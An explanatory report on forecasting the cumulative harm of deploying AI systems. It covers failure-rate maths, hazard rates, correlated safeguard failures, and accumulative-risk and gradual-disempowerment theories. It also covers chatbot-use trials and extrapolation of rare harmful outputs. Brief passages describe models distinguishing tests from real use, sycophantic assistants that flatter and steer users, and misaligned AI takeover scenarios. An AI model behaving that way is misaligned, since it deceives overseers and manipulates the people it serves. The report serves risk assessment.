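# Forecasting the Cumulative Risk of AI Deployment

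## What a forecast of cumulative AI risk has to estimate

Forecasts of cumulative AI risk estimate how much harm AI systems will do over a whole period of use, rather than the harm from one answer or one day. For example, if a developer tests a new language model, finds nothing alarming and judges it safe to release, and millions of people then use it for a year, a forecast would estimate how much harm to expect by the end of that year.

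Test results alone are not enough to estimate how often a model will fail in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a typical test set holds hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in public use handle billions a day, so a failure too rare to appear in the test can still appear after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) add in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that most pre-release tests give little evidence about how often a model will misbehave, because testers choose prompts for their difficulty, the prompts cover too few of the ways people use a model, and models can often distinguish tests from real use.

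Even on a fixed set of prompts, checking one answer per prompt can miss harmful replies that a model sometimes gives. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several small open models. When they took only the most probable answer from Llama-3.1-8B, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. Passing a test is therefore not enough to forecast the year's total harm, which depends on how often failures occur in ordinary use, how much use there is, and how much damage each failure does, none of which the test measured.

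### Harm, hazard, risk and exposure

*Harm* is damage that has occurred, such as deaths, money lost or weakened institutions. A *hazard* is a source of possible harm, such as a model's skill at writing malicious software or its tendency to deceive users. *Risk* is the likelihood of harm combined with its size, over a stated period. These are close to the terms of ordinary safety engineering, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies to the most capable AI models. Usage varies slightly. The glossary in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts an event or activity as a hazard, where a safety engineer would call it a "hazardous event".

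A high score on a hacking test is evidence of a hazard, but the risk also depends on who gets hold of the model, whom they attack and whether the defences hold. A capability score measures none of these, yet people often mistake a hazard for a risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) criticises published attempts to estimate AI risk because they mostly stop at measuring what models can do.

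*Exposure* is the amount of use through which harm can arise, counted in queries, users, agents or firms. The risk lexicon of OPSS, the British government's product-safety office, separates the level of exposure from the risk per unit of exposure. Aviation shows why this distinction is useful. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites the American rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. A fleet that flew 50 million hours a year exactly at that limit would have one such failure every twenty years on average. If it flew twice as many hours, it would average one every ten years, even though the risk per flight hour had not changed.

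Fraud and hacking were common before language models, so a forecast also needs a *baseline* to subtract, the level of harm to expect without AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "marginal risk" for the risk that a new release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. A forecast of all cybercrime can differ enormously from a forecast of the cybercrime that AI adds, even when both are correct.

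### Forecasts, conditional forecasts and scenarios

A *deployment scenario* is a stated set of assumptions about which systems a developer releases, to whom, at what scale and with what safeguards. For example, a company might sell a coding agent to five million subscribers, with a filter that blocks requests for malware and no way for the agent to move money. Changing the filter or the number of subscribers changes the expected harm.

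A *forecast* is a statement of how likely an outcome is by a given date, and anyone can score it once the date has passed. Williams and colleagues came close to making one when they fixed their predicted rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 before looking at the rates in actual use. A *conditional forecast* applies only if a stated scenario occurs. Murray and colleagues give a template for one: if a model exceeds some level on a benchmark, one can be 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion. If no model ever exceeds that level, nobody can score the forecast.

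A careful account of how an AI-assisted attack might unfold can reveal a step that everyone had overlooked, but if it includes no probabilities, a regulator can't use it to weigh the attack against its alternatives. Touzet and colleagues think risk modelling needs both scenarios and numbers, because scenarios identify whole routes to harm that numbers alone leave out, and settling trade-offs requires numbers.

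An unconditional forecast weights each conditional forecast by the probability of its condition. Suppose, for illustration, that fast deployment has a 30% chance and would bring a 10% chance of some disaster, while slow deployment has a 70% chance and would bring a 1% chance. The unconditional forecast is then 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 1%, or 3.7%. Quoting the 10% without its condition would give a risk nearly three times as high as the unconditional forecast.

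### The chance of at least one failure

Take one kind of failure. Let *p* be the chance that a single use produces it and *n* the number of uses. Each use passes without incident with chance 1 − *p*. If the uses are independent, so that knowing how one turned out does not change the odds for any other, then the chance that all of them pass is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one failure is what remains:

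1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Angell and colleagues use simple numbers that serve as an illustration here. The chance of failure per use, *p*, is one in a million, and the number of uses, *n*, is a million a day. The expected number of failures is *n* × *p*, or one a day. The chance of at least one failure on a given day is about 63%, because some days have none and others have two or three. The paper conflates these figures in a footnote that treats the formula for the chance of at least one failure as roughly equal to *n* × *p*, an approximation that works only when *n* × *p* is well below one.

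The same formula explains how the test could find no failures. A developer who tries 1,000 queries on this model has a 99.9% chance of seeing none. After release, the expected number of failures is seven in a week, with a 99.9% chance of at least one. Over a year, the expected number is 365, and the chance of at least one is too close to 100% to be informative. For common harms, a forecaster therefore has to estimate the number of events and their total damage.

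Because risk varies between uses, Jones and colleagues give each query its own probability and multiply the separate chances of passing, which changes the formula to 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). A few dangerous queries can account for most of the total risk. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an average taken over the wrong mix of prompts can be wrong by as much. This problem is called *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions of testing and those of use.

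### When the danger changes over time

The second formula suits events that happen once, or whose first occurrence is what matters, such as the first AI-assisted attack to shut down a national power grid. It uses the *hazard rate*, *h*(*t*), which is the chance per unit of time that the event happens at time *t*, given that it has not happened yet. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, compares this rate to a speedometer reading, which gives the speed at one instant and may change by the next.

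Cut the period from now until some end date *T* into very short slices. The chance of getting through a slice safely is one minus the hazard rate times the length of the slice. Multiply those chances together, make the slices ever shorter, and the product becomes an exponential. The chance of the event by time *T* is

1 − exp(−∫*h*(*t*)d*t*)

The integral sign ∫ means adding up the hazard rate over every moment from 0 to *T*, and exp means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets. The integral is the cumulative hazard, which corresponds to the earlier *n* × *p*. A cumulative hazard of one again gives a probability of 63%.

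The rates below are illustrative, not estimates. Each case covers 25 years and starts at a rate of 1% a year, which either stays constant or changes once a year.

| Hazard rate | Rate in the last year | Cumulative hazard | Chance of the event within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1% | 0.25 | about 22% |
| Grows 10% a year | 9.8% | 0.98 | about 63% |
| Falls 10% a year | 0.08% | 0.09 | about 9% |

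All three start at the same rate, so even a perfect measurement of this year's risk would not tell them apart. The cumulative risk depends mostly on how the rate is assumed to change, and over longer periods it depends almost entirely on that. Sepulveda-Jimenez compared several hazard models for an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation within 1,000 years, a much wider question than AI risk, and got central estimates from about 0.01 to about 0.49. Almost all of that spread came from the choice of model. It seems fair to treat any single long-range figure as mainly a result of what the forecaster assumed about how the rate changes.

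The formula can be misused in two ways. The first is applying it to events that recur, such as fraud. NIST restricts hazard rates to first failures, so for recurring events one tracks the expected number instead. The second is confusing the total risk with the rate. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* lists this among the errors that inflate estimates of the value of preventing human extinction and comparable disasters. In the constant case above, a policy that eliminated the danger for one year would lower the 25-year chance only from 22.1% to 21.3%. A policy has to lower the rate year after year to reduce the total risk much.

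### Why totals grow

Repeated use alone makes failures accumulate. A model that fails on average once per million uses, and is used a million times a day, is expected to fail 365 times in a year, even if the model, its users and the world never change.

Growing use also raises the expected total, to about 527 if daily use of the same model doubles smoothly over the year. In the second formula, growing use raises the hazard rate, which is the chance per use times the number of uses per unit of time. A hazard rate that climbs 10% a year may therefore reflect more dangerous systems or equally safe systems used 10% more often, and the two call for quite different remedies.

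Harms can also *compound* rather than simply add up, when earlier harms change the likelihood or size of later ones. For example, stolen passwords can enable further thefts. When harms compound, *p* is no longer fixed for each use, so multiplying separate chances gives the wrong answer.

### Why independence matters most

An error in *p* has a predictable effect. Doubling *p* doubles the expected harm and, while the chance of an event is small, roughly doubles that chance too. Wrongly assuming independence can leave the expected harm unchanged but distort both the chance of an event and the spread of possible harm.

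In the example of a million uses a day, the failures could instead have a common cause, a hidden flaw that the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having. If the model has the flaw, one use in a thousand goes wrong; otherwise none do. The average chance of failure per use is still one in a million, and the expected total is still 365 a year. With independent failures, the year would very probably bring between 310 and 420 of them. With the common flaw, there is a 99.9% chance of none and a 0.1% chance of about 365,000. The chance of at least one failure on any given day falls from 63% to 0.1%, but the worst case is roughly a thousand times worse.

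The second picture is a natural fit for AI because millions of people use copies of the same model, one update changes every copy at once, and a trick for getting around the safeguards works for everyone who reads about it. Insurers face the same difficulty when many clients can lose money at once.

Wrongly assuming that failures are independent is most dangerous when the failures are those of safeguards. Three filters that each miss 1% of harmful requests will together miss one in a million if their misses are independent. If all three miss the same requests, they will together miss one in a hundred, which is 10,000 times as many. As NIST states it, the rule of multiplying the probabilities for separate components applies only when the components are independent. Yet Touzet and colleagues find that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook dependence between events.

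Uncertainty about the hazard rate also makes the risks in different years dependent on each other. If the rate is known to be 1% a year, the chance of the event within a century is 63%. If the rate is equally likely to be zero or 2%, its average is still 1%, but the chance over the century is only 43%. Each year without the event is some evidence that the true rate is zero.

These calculations do not yet include the size of the harm. If each of the 365 yearly failures costs $1,000, the expected loss is $365,000 a year. A one-in-10,000 yearly chance of a $10 billion loss has an expected loss of $1 million a year, though in almost every year nothing is lost. The part of the total that comes from rare, very large losses is called *tail risk*, and a short record will usually contain no such loss.

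### Where the numbers come from

A forecast needs evidence for the chance of harm per use, the amount of use, the path of the hazard rate, the size of the losses and the links between them. No method supplies all five. Jones and colleagues extrapolate across up to three orders of magnitude in the number of queries, but turning a query count into a date requires a separate estimate of usage. Murray and colleagues model damage per year and do not claim that their method covers diffuse harms that cascade over time, such as disruption of the labour market. Counts of past incidents are also a poor measure of harms that build up over time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which uses media-reported incidents up to August 2026, rates one category of harm as limited at present but with effects that accumulate. The horizons in the table are rough.

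| Kind of evidence | What it measures | How far ahead it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Theories of compounding harm | Ways in which one harm makes others likelier or worse | Any period, but without dates |
| Extrapolation from small tests | Chance of a rare failure across many queries | About 1,000 times the queries in the test |
| Simulated deployment | Rate of misbehaviour in realistic conversations | The next release |
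| Records of incidents and losses | Harm that somebody noticed and reported | The near future, if conditions hold |
| Causal risk models | Likelihood and size of harm along a stated path | Usually a year, at a stated level of capability |
| Insurance-style loss models | Spread of possible losses, including very large ones | Usually the term of a policy |
| Expert panels | Informed judgement about events with little or no record | Decades |
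| Written scenarios | Possible sequences of events | Years to decades, often with no probability |

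## Theories of how separate harms compound

Several recent papers try to explain how AI harms could compound, with earlier damage making later damage more likely or worse. They contain almost no numbers, but a forecaster can use them to decide what to measure and whether to expect the hazard rate to rise or fall.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Much of the argument concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord treats an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". Kasirzadeh considers this the conventional view and presents an alternative in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024).

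Her decisive hypothesis is about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. It locates existential risk in "the possibility of abrupt large-scale events" that lead to human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Her accumulative hypothesis is that existential risks from AI result from "the build-up of a series of smaller, lower-severity disruptions over time", which gradually weaken the resilience of society's systems "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

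She illustrates the decisive kind with a well-known thought experiment in which someone tells a superintelligence to make as many paperclips as possible. It acquires computers, then factories and power plants. Each acquisition makes the next one easier, and nothing counteracts this process, which has a single cause.

Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the story, fake images and tailored propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into homes through networked fridges and mirrors, and governments of every kind watch their citizens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth.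 She invented these figures for the story, and they are not predictions.

In this scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts stop essential services and crash financial markets that AI had already made unstable. The crash leads to riots, and order is harder to restore because years of disinformation have set people against one another. AI systems that made minor errors in calm conditions make serious ones in the turmoil, and the failures spread to hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to act together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

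A healthier society might have survived the same attack. Ord's definition is more compatible with this story than Kasirzadeh allows, since he is defining what counts as a catastrophe, and a long decline can still have a decisive last step. The more useful difference is that a forecaster who takes the decisive view estimates the chance of the shock, while one who takes the accumulative view gives at least as much weight to the condition of the society it hits.

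### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over economies, states and cultures without a shock. It argues that these systems have served human interests fairly well because they needed humans to run. People influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also unintentionally, because the systems depend on human labour and thought. If AI becomes a better substitute for that labour and thought, the unintentional influence disappears and the deliberate influence weakens.

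About 60% of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of GDP. Workers earn money and spend it, so firms make what workers want. If AI does the work, that money no longer goes mainly to workers, and firms have less reason to serve them.

States need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens, so they have less reason to answer to them. The same might be true of a government that lived on taxes from AI companies. If it also automated its police and army, it would no longer have police officers or soldiers who could refuse an order.

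Ideas have always needed people to hold them, so ideas that badly damaged the communities holding them tended to disappear along with those communities. This limited harmful ideas, though only loosely. AI systems that write, select and pass on ideas could keep harmful ones going without that limit.

The three then reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, and the friendlier laws and attitudes that result bring them more profit. Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI to pay everyone an income would only move the problem to the state, because citizens would rely on the state for income when the state no longer needed them.

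"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy and food because AI systems outbid them. Either could happen without an AI that seeks power or an identifiable moment of catastrophe.

### Harm without a harmful answer

The position paper *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) applies a related idea to individual users. It reports no measurements. Its Trajectory Neglect Thesis is that safety work underestimates harms that depend on a history of use, because it concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. In particular, finding no unacceptable answers in a sample does not show that a system is safe for sustained use.

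In one hypothetical case, someone keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Every reply is kind, plausible and within the rules. But over many sessions the assistant keeps endorsing the same account and learns which explanations the person accepts, until the person finds it hard to consider any other. The formula for repeated risk would not capture this harm. Because no single use fails, the calculated risk stays at zero however long the person keeps asking.

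Li and colleagues give three reasons why such harm is hard to detect. Unlike a dangerous answer, a slow loss of independent judgement leaves no record that can be copied and inspected. If a user grows isolated, the assistant may have caused the isolation, or the user may have turned to the assistant because of it. An average over all users can also hide harm to one group.

Li and colleagues cite research on social media that lends the idea some support. One study found that people who received approval for expressing moral outrage online expressed more of it later. Another found that social media use was associated with higher momentary well-being in some adolescents, lower well-being in others, and little or no difference in the rest. Li and colleagues treat these results as a guide to what to test in chatbots and don't claim that the effects carry over.

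They also describe a possible loop in which flattery keeps a user talking, the user reveals private details, and the system exploits those details to steer the user. They say existing studies do not establish the whole loop.

### A small model of harm and recovery

All three theories turn on whether damage arrives faster than people repair it. The model below is an illustration with invented numbers, and it treats harm as a stock, like water in a leaking bath. Each year new harm flows in and society repairs a fixed share of what is there:

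next year's stock = this year's stock + inflow − recovery rate × this year's stock

The stock of unrepaired harm stops growing when it equals the inflow of new harm divided by the recovery rate, because repairs then match the inflow. With an inflow of 10 units a year, the stock levels off at 50 units if the recovery rate is 20% a year and at 200 if it is 5%. Starting from zero, the two stocks would reach 18 and 19.5 units after two years, so they would be hard to tell apart from early measurements.

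Now add a second stock, so that *A* might stand for economic damage and *B* for political damage. Each has its own inflow, *a* or *b*, and its own recovery rate, *r*₁ or *r*₂. Each also feeds the other. The coupling *c*₁ is the yearly damage to *A* from each unit of *B*, and *c*₂ is the reverse:

yearly change in *A* = *a* + *c*₁*B* − *r*₁*A*

yearly change in *B* = *b* + *c*₂*A* − *r*₂*B*

Whether economic and political damage level off or keep growing depends on how much new economic damage each unit of economic damage eventually causes. Society repairs economic damage at rate *r*₁, so one unit adds *c*₂/*r*₁ units of political damage before it fades. Political damage fades at rate *r*₂, so each unit of it adds *c*₁/*r*₂ units of economic damage. One unit of economic damage therefore produces *c*₁*c*₂/(*r*₁*r*₂) new units. If this ratio is less than one, each round of damage is smaller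 than the last and both stocks level off. If it is more than one, the product of the couplings exceeds the product of the recovery rates, and both stocks grow without limit.

The table gives the size of each stock when both have an inflow of 10, a recovery rate of 20% and the same coupling. The product of the recovery rates is 0.04.

| Coupling each way | Product of couplings | After 5 years | After 50 years | Final level |
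|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 34 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 41 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.19 | 0.036 | 49 | 395 | 1,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 55 | 2,093 | None |

After five years, the largest stock is less than twice the smallest, even though one of them will never stop growing. A forecaster with five years of slightly noisy data could not tell which row matched reality.

In the model, a runaway also requires economic and political damage to worsen each other. If economic damage worsened politics but political damage had no effect on the economy, one coupling would be zero, so the product of the two couplings would be zero and both stocks would level off. Evidence that AI harms both the economy and politics is therefore not enough to support Kulveit and colleagues' argument, which also needs evidence that each kind of damage worsens the other, and by how much.

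A further change to the model with one stock adds Kasirzadeh's triggering event. The recovery rate now drops from 20% to 5% whenever the stock is above 40, because the damage has reached the institutions that do the repairing. With an inflow of 7, the stock levels off at 35, below the threshold. A single shock of 10 then lifts the stock to 45, repair slows, and the same inflow carries the stock towards 140. If the shock had come when the stock was at 20, society would have absorbed it. Getting back below 40 by reducing the inflow alone would mean cutting it from 7 to under 2, so the damage is much easier to prevent than to reverse.

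Nobody has measured these couplings, recovery rates or thresholds for AI. Kasirzadeh calls for simulations of this general kind and for ways to check them against historical data.

### Whether recovery keeps pace

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, as though people would not resist their own decline. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, unions in the creative industries have struck over AI and demanded protective rules. He adds that the professionals whose jobs AI threatens may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were.

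He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has strong traditions of job protection and social security, and the Chinese government tightly controls companies and public debate, so either might absorb shocks that the United States would not. This divergence is a particular problem for Kulveit and colleagues, because they describe disempowerment as global and permanent.

Jedlička's complaint is slightly overstated. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk includes partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues devote a section to whether the economy, culture and the state could keep one another in check. Resistance can also reinforce a feedback loop, as in one of Kasirzadeh's examples, where citizens resist surveillance and the government responds with more of it. Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived.

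Gradual harm leaves time to respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique that its author calls very rough, argues that most of the work can wait, because people will understand the problem far better once it has begun and will have powerful AI to help them solve it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that understanding will be enough, because a country that limits AI to protect its citizens' influence may fall behind one that doesn't, and companies will try harder to get round a rule the more it costs them. They also point out that societies took decades to become wary of spam, online radicalisation and addictive feeds, and they expect AI to produce subtler versions faster than people can learn to recognise them.

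The underlying disagreement is about how the recovery rate changes as harm grows. Jedlička expects it to rise because injured people organise. Kulveit and colleagues expect it to fall, because a strike works only if the employer needs workers, and a revolt is hard to win against an automated army. The historical evidence supports Jedlička, but it comes entirely from societies that depended on human labour, so it can't show what would happen in one that didn't. The historical pattern seems the better guide for the next few years, while employers and governments still need people, but it becomes less reliable for longer-term forecasts.

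### Whether any evidence could count against them

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that her model is too complex and unpredictable to be useful. She replies that the complexity is an advantage because it reflects how the world works, and that it calls for monitoring thresholds and early warning signs. This is a good reason to try monitoring, but it doesn't show that monitoring would work. Her diagram has no units on its time axis, and its line rises with temporary dips, so a quiet decade or a clear improvement would be consistent with it.

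*Gradual Disempowerment* has a similar difficulty. Kulveit and colleagues say that relative disempowerment could look like prosperity, with rapid growth and new technology. In their simplified picture of automation, wages rise at first and collapse only as the last human tasks disappear, so both rising and falling wages would fit the theory.

Both theories are about what could happen, so a finite run of good years can't refute them. The separate links are easier to test. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the shares of GDP that go to labour and, separately, to AI, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the effectiveness of democratic mechanisms. A conditional forecast could connect two of these measures. For example, if labour's share falls by ten percentage points in some countries, then within a stated number of years public opinion should have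 less effect on policy there than in similar countries where the share held steady. If several such countries showed no difference, the link from economy to state would look weak.

When this literature gives a probability, it is a personal judgement. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that ends in extinction, with most of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040. His estimate is more useful than most because it includes dates. But it does not follow from the theory, and someone who accepted all of the theory's mechanisms could just as consistently estimate 2%.

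### A distinct risk or a route to a familiar one

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that gradual disempowerment is not a separate risk. Even if human labour becomes worthless, some people will still own capital, and by default they will receive the income from AI. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would, with honest AI advisers, foresee their own loss of power and agree to prevent it. The paper therefore expects that the likely result is either extreme concentration of power among a few people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its users do not share. Its rough guess is that an outcome where alignment is solved but all humans still lose power is about ten times less likely than either.

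Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to doubt that ownership protects anyone for long. England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. People whose labour nobody needs may also be too weak to defend their property rights.

The critique ends up giving a stronger version of the theory it attacks. In this version, about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs compete to sell assistants that flatter their users and play down long-term dangers. Customers come to accept that AIs will sometimes pursue worthless projects of their own, and they adopt beliefs that justify this. Humans direct a shrinking share of resources, though no AI has tried to seize anything. The author found this version more convincing than expected.

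Whether people lost their influence to machines or to a few hundred owners of machines would make little practical difference to most of them, but the classification matters to a forecaster, who might otherwise count the same harm twice. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, a cyberattack triggers the collapse, so someone who estimates the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack and then adds a separate figure for accumulative risk counts part of the danger twice. It is safer to treat accumulated damage as raising the chance that a given attack leads to collapse. Gradual disempowerment needs no trigger and could have its own estimate, provided the forecast doesn't already count the same outcome as concentration of power.

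### Experiments on repeated chatbot use

Researchers can test experimentally whether a chatbot's effects on one person build up, though they can't run such experiments on whole states. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), the largest trial discussed here, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. They then measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences.

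People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end of the month, reported more problematic use, and socialised less, even after controlling for their starting levels. In the first version of the paper, the regression coefficients for daily use were 0.03 for loneliness, on a scale from 1 to 4, and 0.10 for dependence, on a scale from 1 to 5. The coefficient for initial loneliness was 0.88, so people mostly finished about as lonely as they began.

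Fang and colleagues randomised the type of chatbot and the topic, but not the amount of use, so the worrying association between heavier use and worse outcomes does not establish cause. People whose month was going badly may have talked to the chatbot more. The first version of the study reported that voice and topic made a difference, but according to Li and colleagues, the updated report found no significant effects of the assigned conditions on the measured outcomes.

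The study also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across all conditions, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) makes the same criticism. It also describes an earlier study in which people had seven five-minute conversations with a chatbot over three weeks and did not come to see it as a friend.

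Daily use in the trial averaged 5.32 minutes, barely above the required minimum, and changed little over the four weeks. Use should have risen if talking to the chatbot made people want to talk to it more, but a spiral that affected only a few people might not move the average. The heaviest user averaged nearly 28 minutes a day. The low average use also makes the trial a weak test of what happens to someone who confides in a companion for hours.

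Other experiments have had mixed results. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues in which three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot, one that agrees too readily, affected how people sought advice and left them less satisfied with human company. They also cite studies of AI companions that found momentary reductions in loneliness over a week of use. The two results are compatible, since a chatbot can briefly relieve loneliness each time someone uses it and still make human company less satisfying.

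To show compounding, an experiment would have to find that ten minutes of chatbot use did more harm in the eighth week than in the first, or that earlier harm led people to use the chatbot more. A lasting effect is not enough evidence, and an effect that grows by the same amount every week is simple addition. The experiment would have to randomly assign how much people use the chatbot, include a group with no chatbot, and measure the effects at many points in time. To estimate a recovery rate, the researchers would also have to take the chatbot away and keep measuring.

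## Predicting rare failures from small tests

Finding out whether harms compound could take years, but before release a developer can measure one part of the risk, the chance that a single answer goes wrong. The size of the test limits how precise that measurement can be. If 1,000 test queries produce no failures, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. For a model that answers a billion queries a day, that could mean up to three million failures a day. To show directly that the rate is below one in a billion, the developer would need about three billion answers without a failure.

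Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, proposed measuring how close each test query comes to causing a failure, then extrapolating from the queries that come closest.

### How close a query comes to failing

A language model can give different answers to the same query. The *elicitation probability* of a query is the chance that a single answer shows a particular behaviour, such as giving dangerous instructions. If a model complies with a dangerous request once in 10,000 tries, the elicitation probability is about 0.0001.

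Much of the risk in a deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and the more queries users send, the higher the highest one is likely to be. Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities from this pattern:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among all the queries in a deployment. It roughly measures the most effective attack that users will send.
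- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. It counts the queries that cause the behaviour routinely.
- *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one bad answer if the model answers every query once, which follows from the formula for repeated independent uses. It can be high even when no single query is likely to fail.

### Extending a straight line

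The method first converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

*ψ* = −log(−log *p*)

Both logarithms are natural. The inner one makes −log *p* proportional to the number of zeros in the odds, so it is 13.8 for one in a million and twice that for one in a trillion. The outer logarithm compresses the scale again. With the minus signs, a higher score means a more dangerous query. The score has no upper limit, so a line through the scores can keep rising without implying a probability above 100%.

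The next step is to rank the scores. In a test of *m* queries, the highest score stands for the level that one query in *m* + 1 exceeds, the next highest for the level that two in *m* + 1 exceed, and so on. Writing *S* for the fraction of queries above a given score, the method fits a straight line to the ten highest scores by ordinary least squares:

log *S* = *aψ* + *b*

The slope *a* is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. To forecast the worst of *n* queries, set *S* to 1/*n* and solve for the score:

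*ψ* = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

Converting the score back gives the probability, *p* = exp(−exp(−*ψ*)).

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives the reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws tends to follow one of three distributions. For one of these, the Gumbel, log *S* falls in a nearly straight line at the top of the range. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve during training. The analogy is loose, so the case for the method depends mainly on how accurate its predictions are.

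### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer tests 999 queries. The most dangerous has an elicitation probability of one in a million, the tenth most dangerous has a probability of one in a trillion, and the eight between them lie on the line through those two points. The fit gives *a* = −3.32 and *b* = −15.63.

| Rarity of the query | Score | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
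| 1 in 100 | −3.32 | one in a trillion | Tenth highest in the test |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.63 | one in a million | Highest in the test |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.93 | one in a thousand | Extrapolation |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.24 | about 3% | Extrapolation |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | −0.55 | about 18% | Extrapolation |

For 100,000 queries, log *n* is 11.51, so the score is −(11.51 − 15.63)/(−3.32), or −1.24, and the probability is about 3%. As the queries become ten times rarer, the number of zeros in the odds falls from twelve to six. Along the straight line, that number halves again for every further factor of ten.

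The same line predicts a behaviour frequency of about one in 385,000, meaning that about one query in 385,000 would produce the behaviour at least 10% of the time. One answer to each of the 999 test queries would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of including a failure, but the line predicts that this chance, the aggregate risk, is 14% for 100,000 queries and 77% for a million.

The expected number of failures is about 1.5 in a million queries and about 1,500 in a billion. The worst-query risk for a billion queries is 81%, which is a poor guide to the scale of the problem.

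The forecast is sensitive to the slope, which has to be estimated from ten scores from one test. If each tenfold increase in queries divided the number of zeros by 1.6 instead of 2, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries would fall from 3% to 0.5%. If it divided the number by 2.5, the forecast would rise to 11%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base version of each, which had not yet been trained as an assistant.

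The baseline is a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and forecasts from the curve's upper end. Ordinary queries therefore influence its forecast as much as extreme ones do. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of 10, and 2 means a factor of 100.

| Quantity forecast | Straight-line method | Log-normal baseline |
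|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous information: behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous information: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

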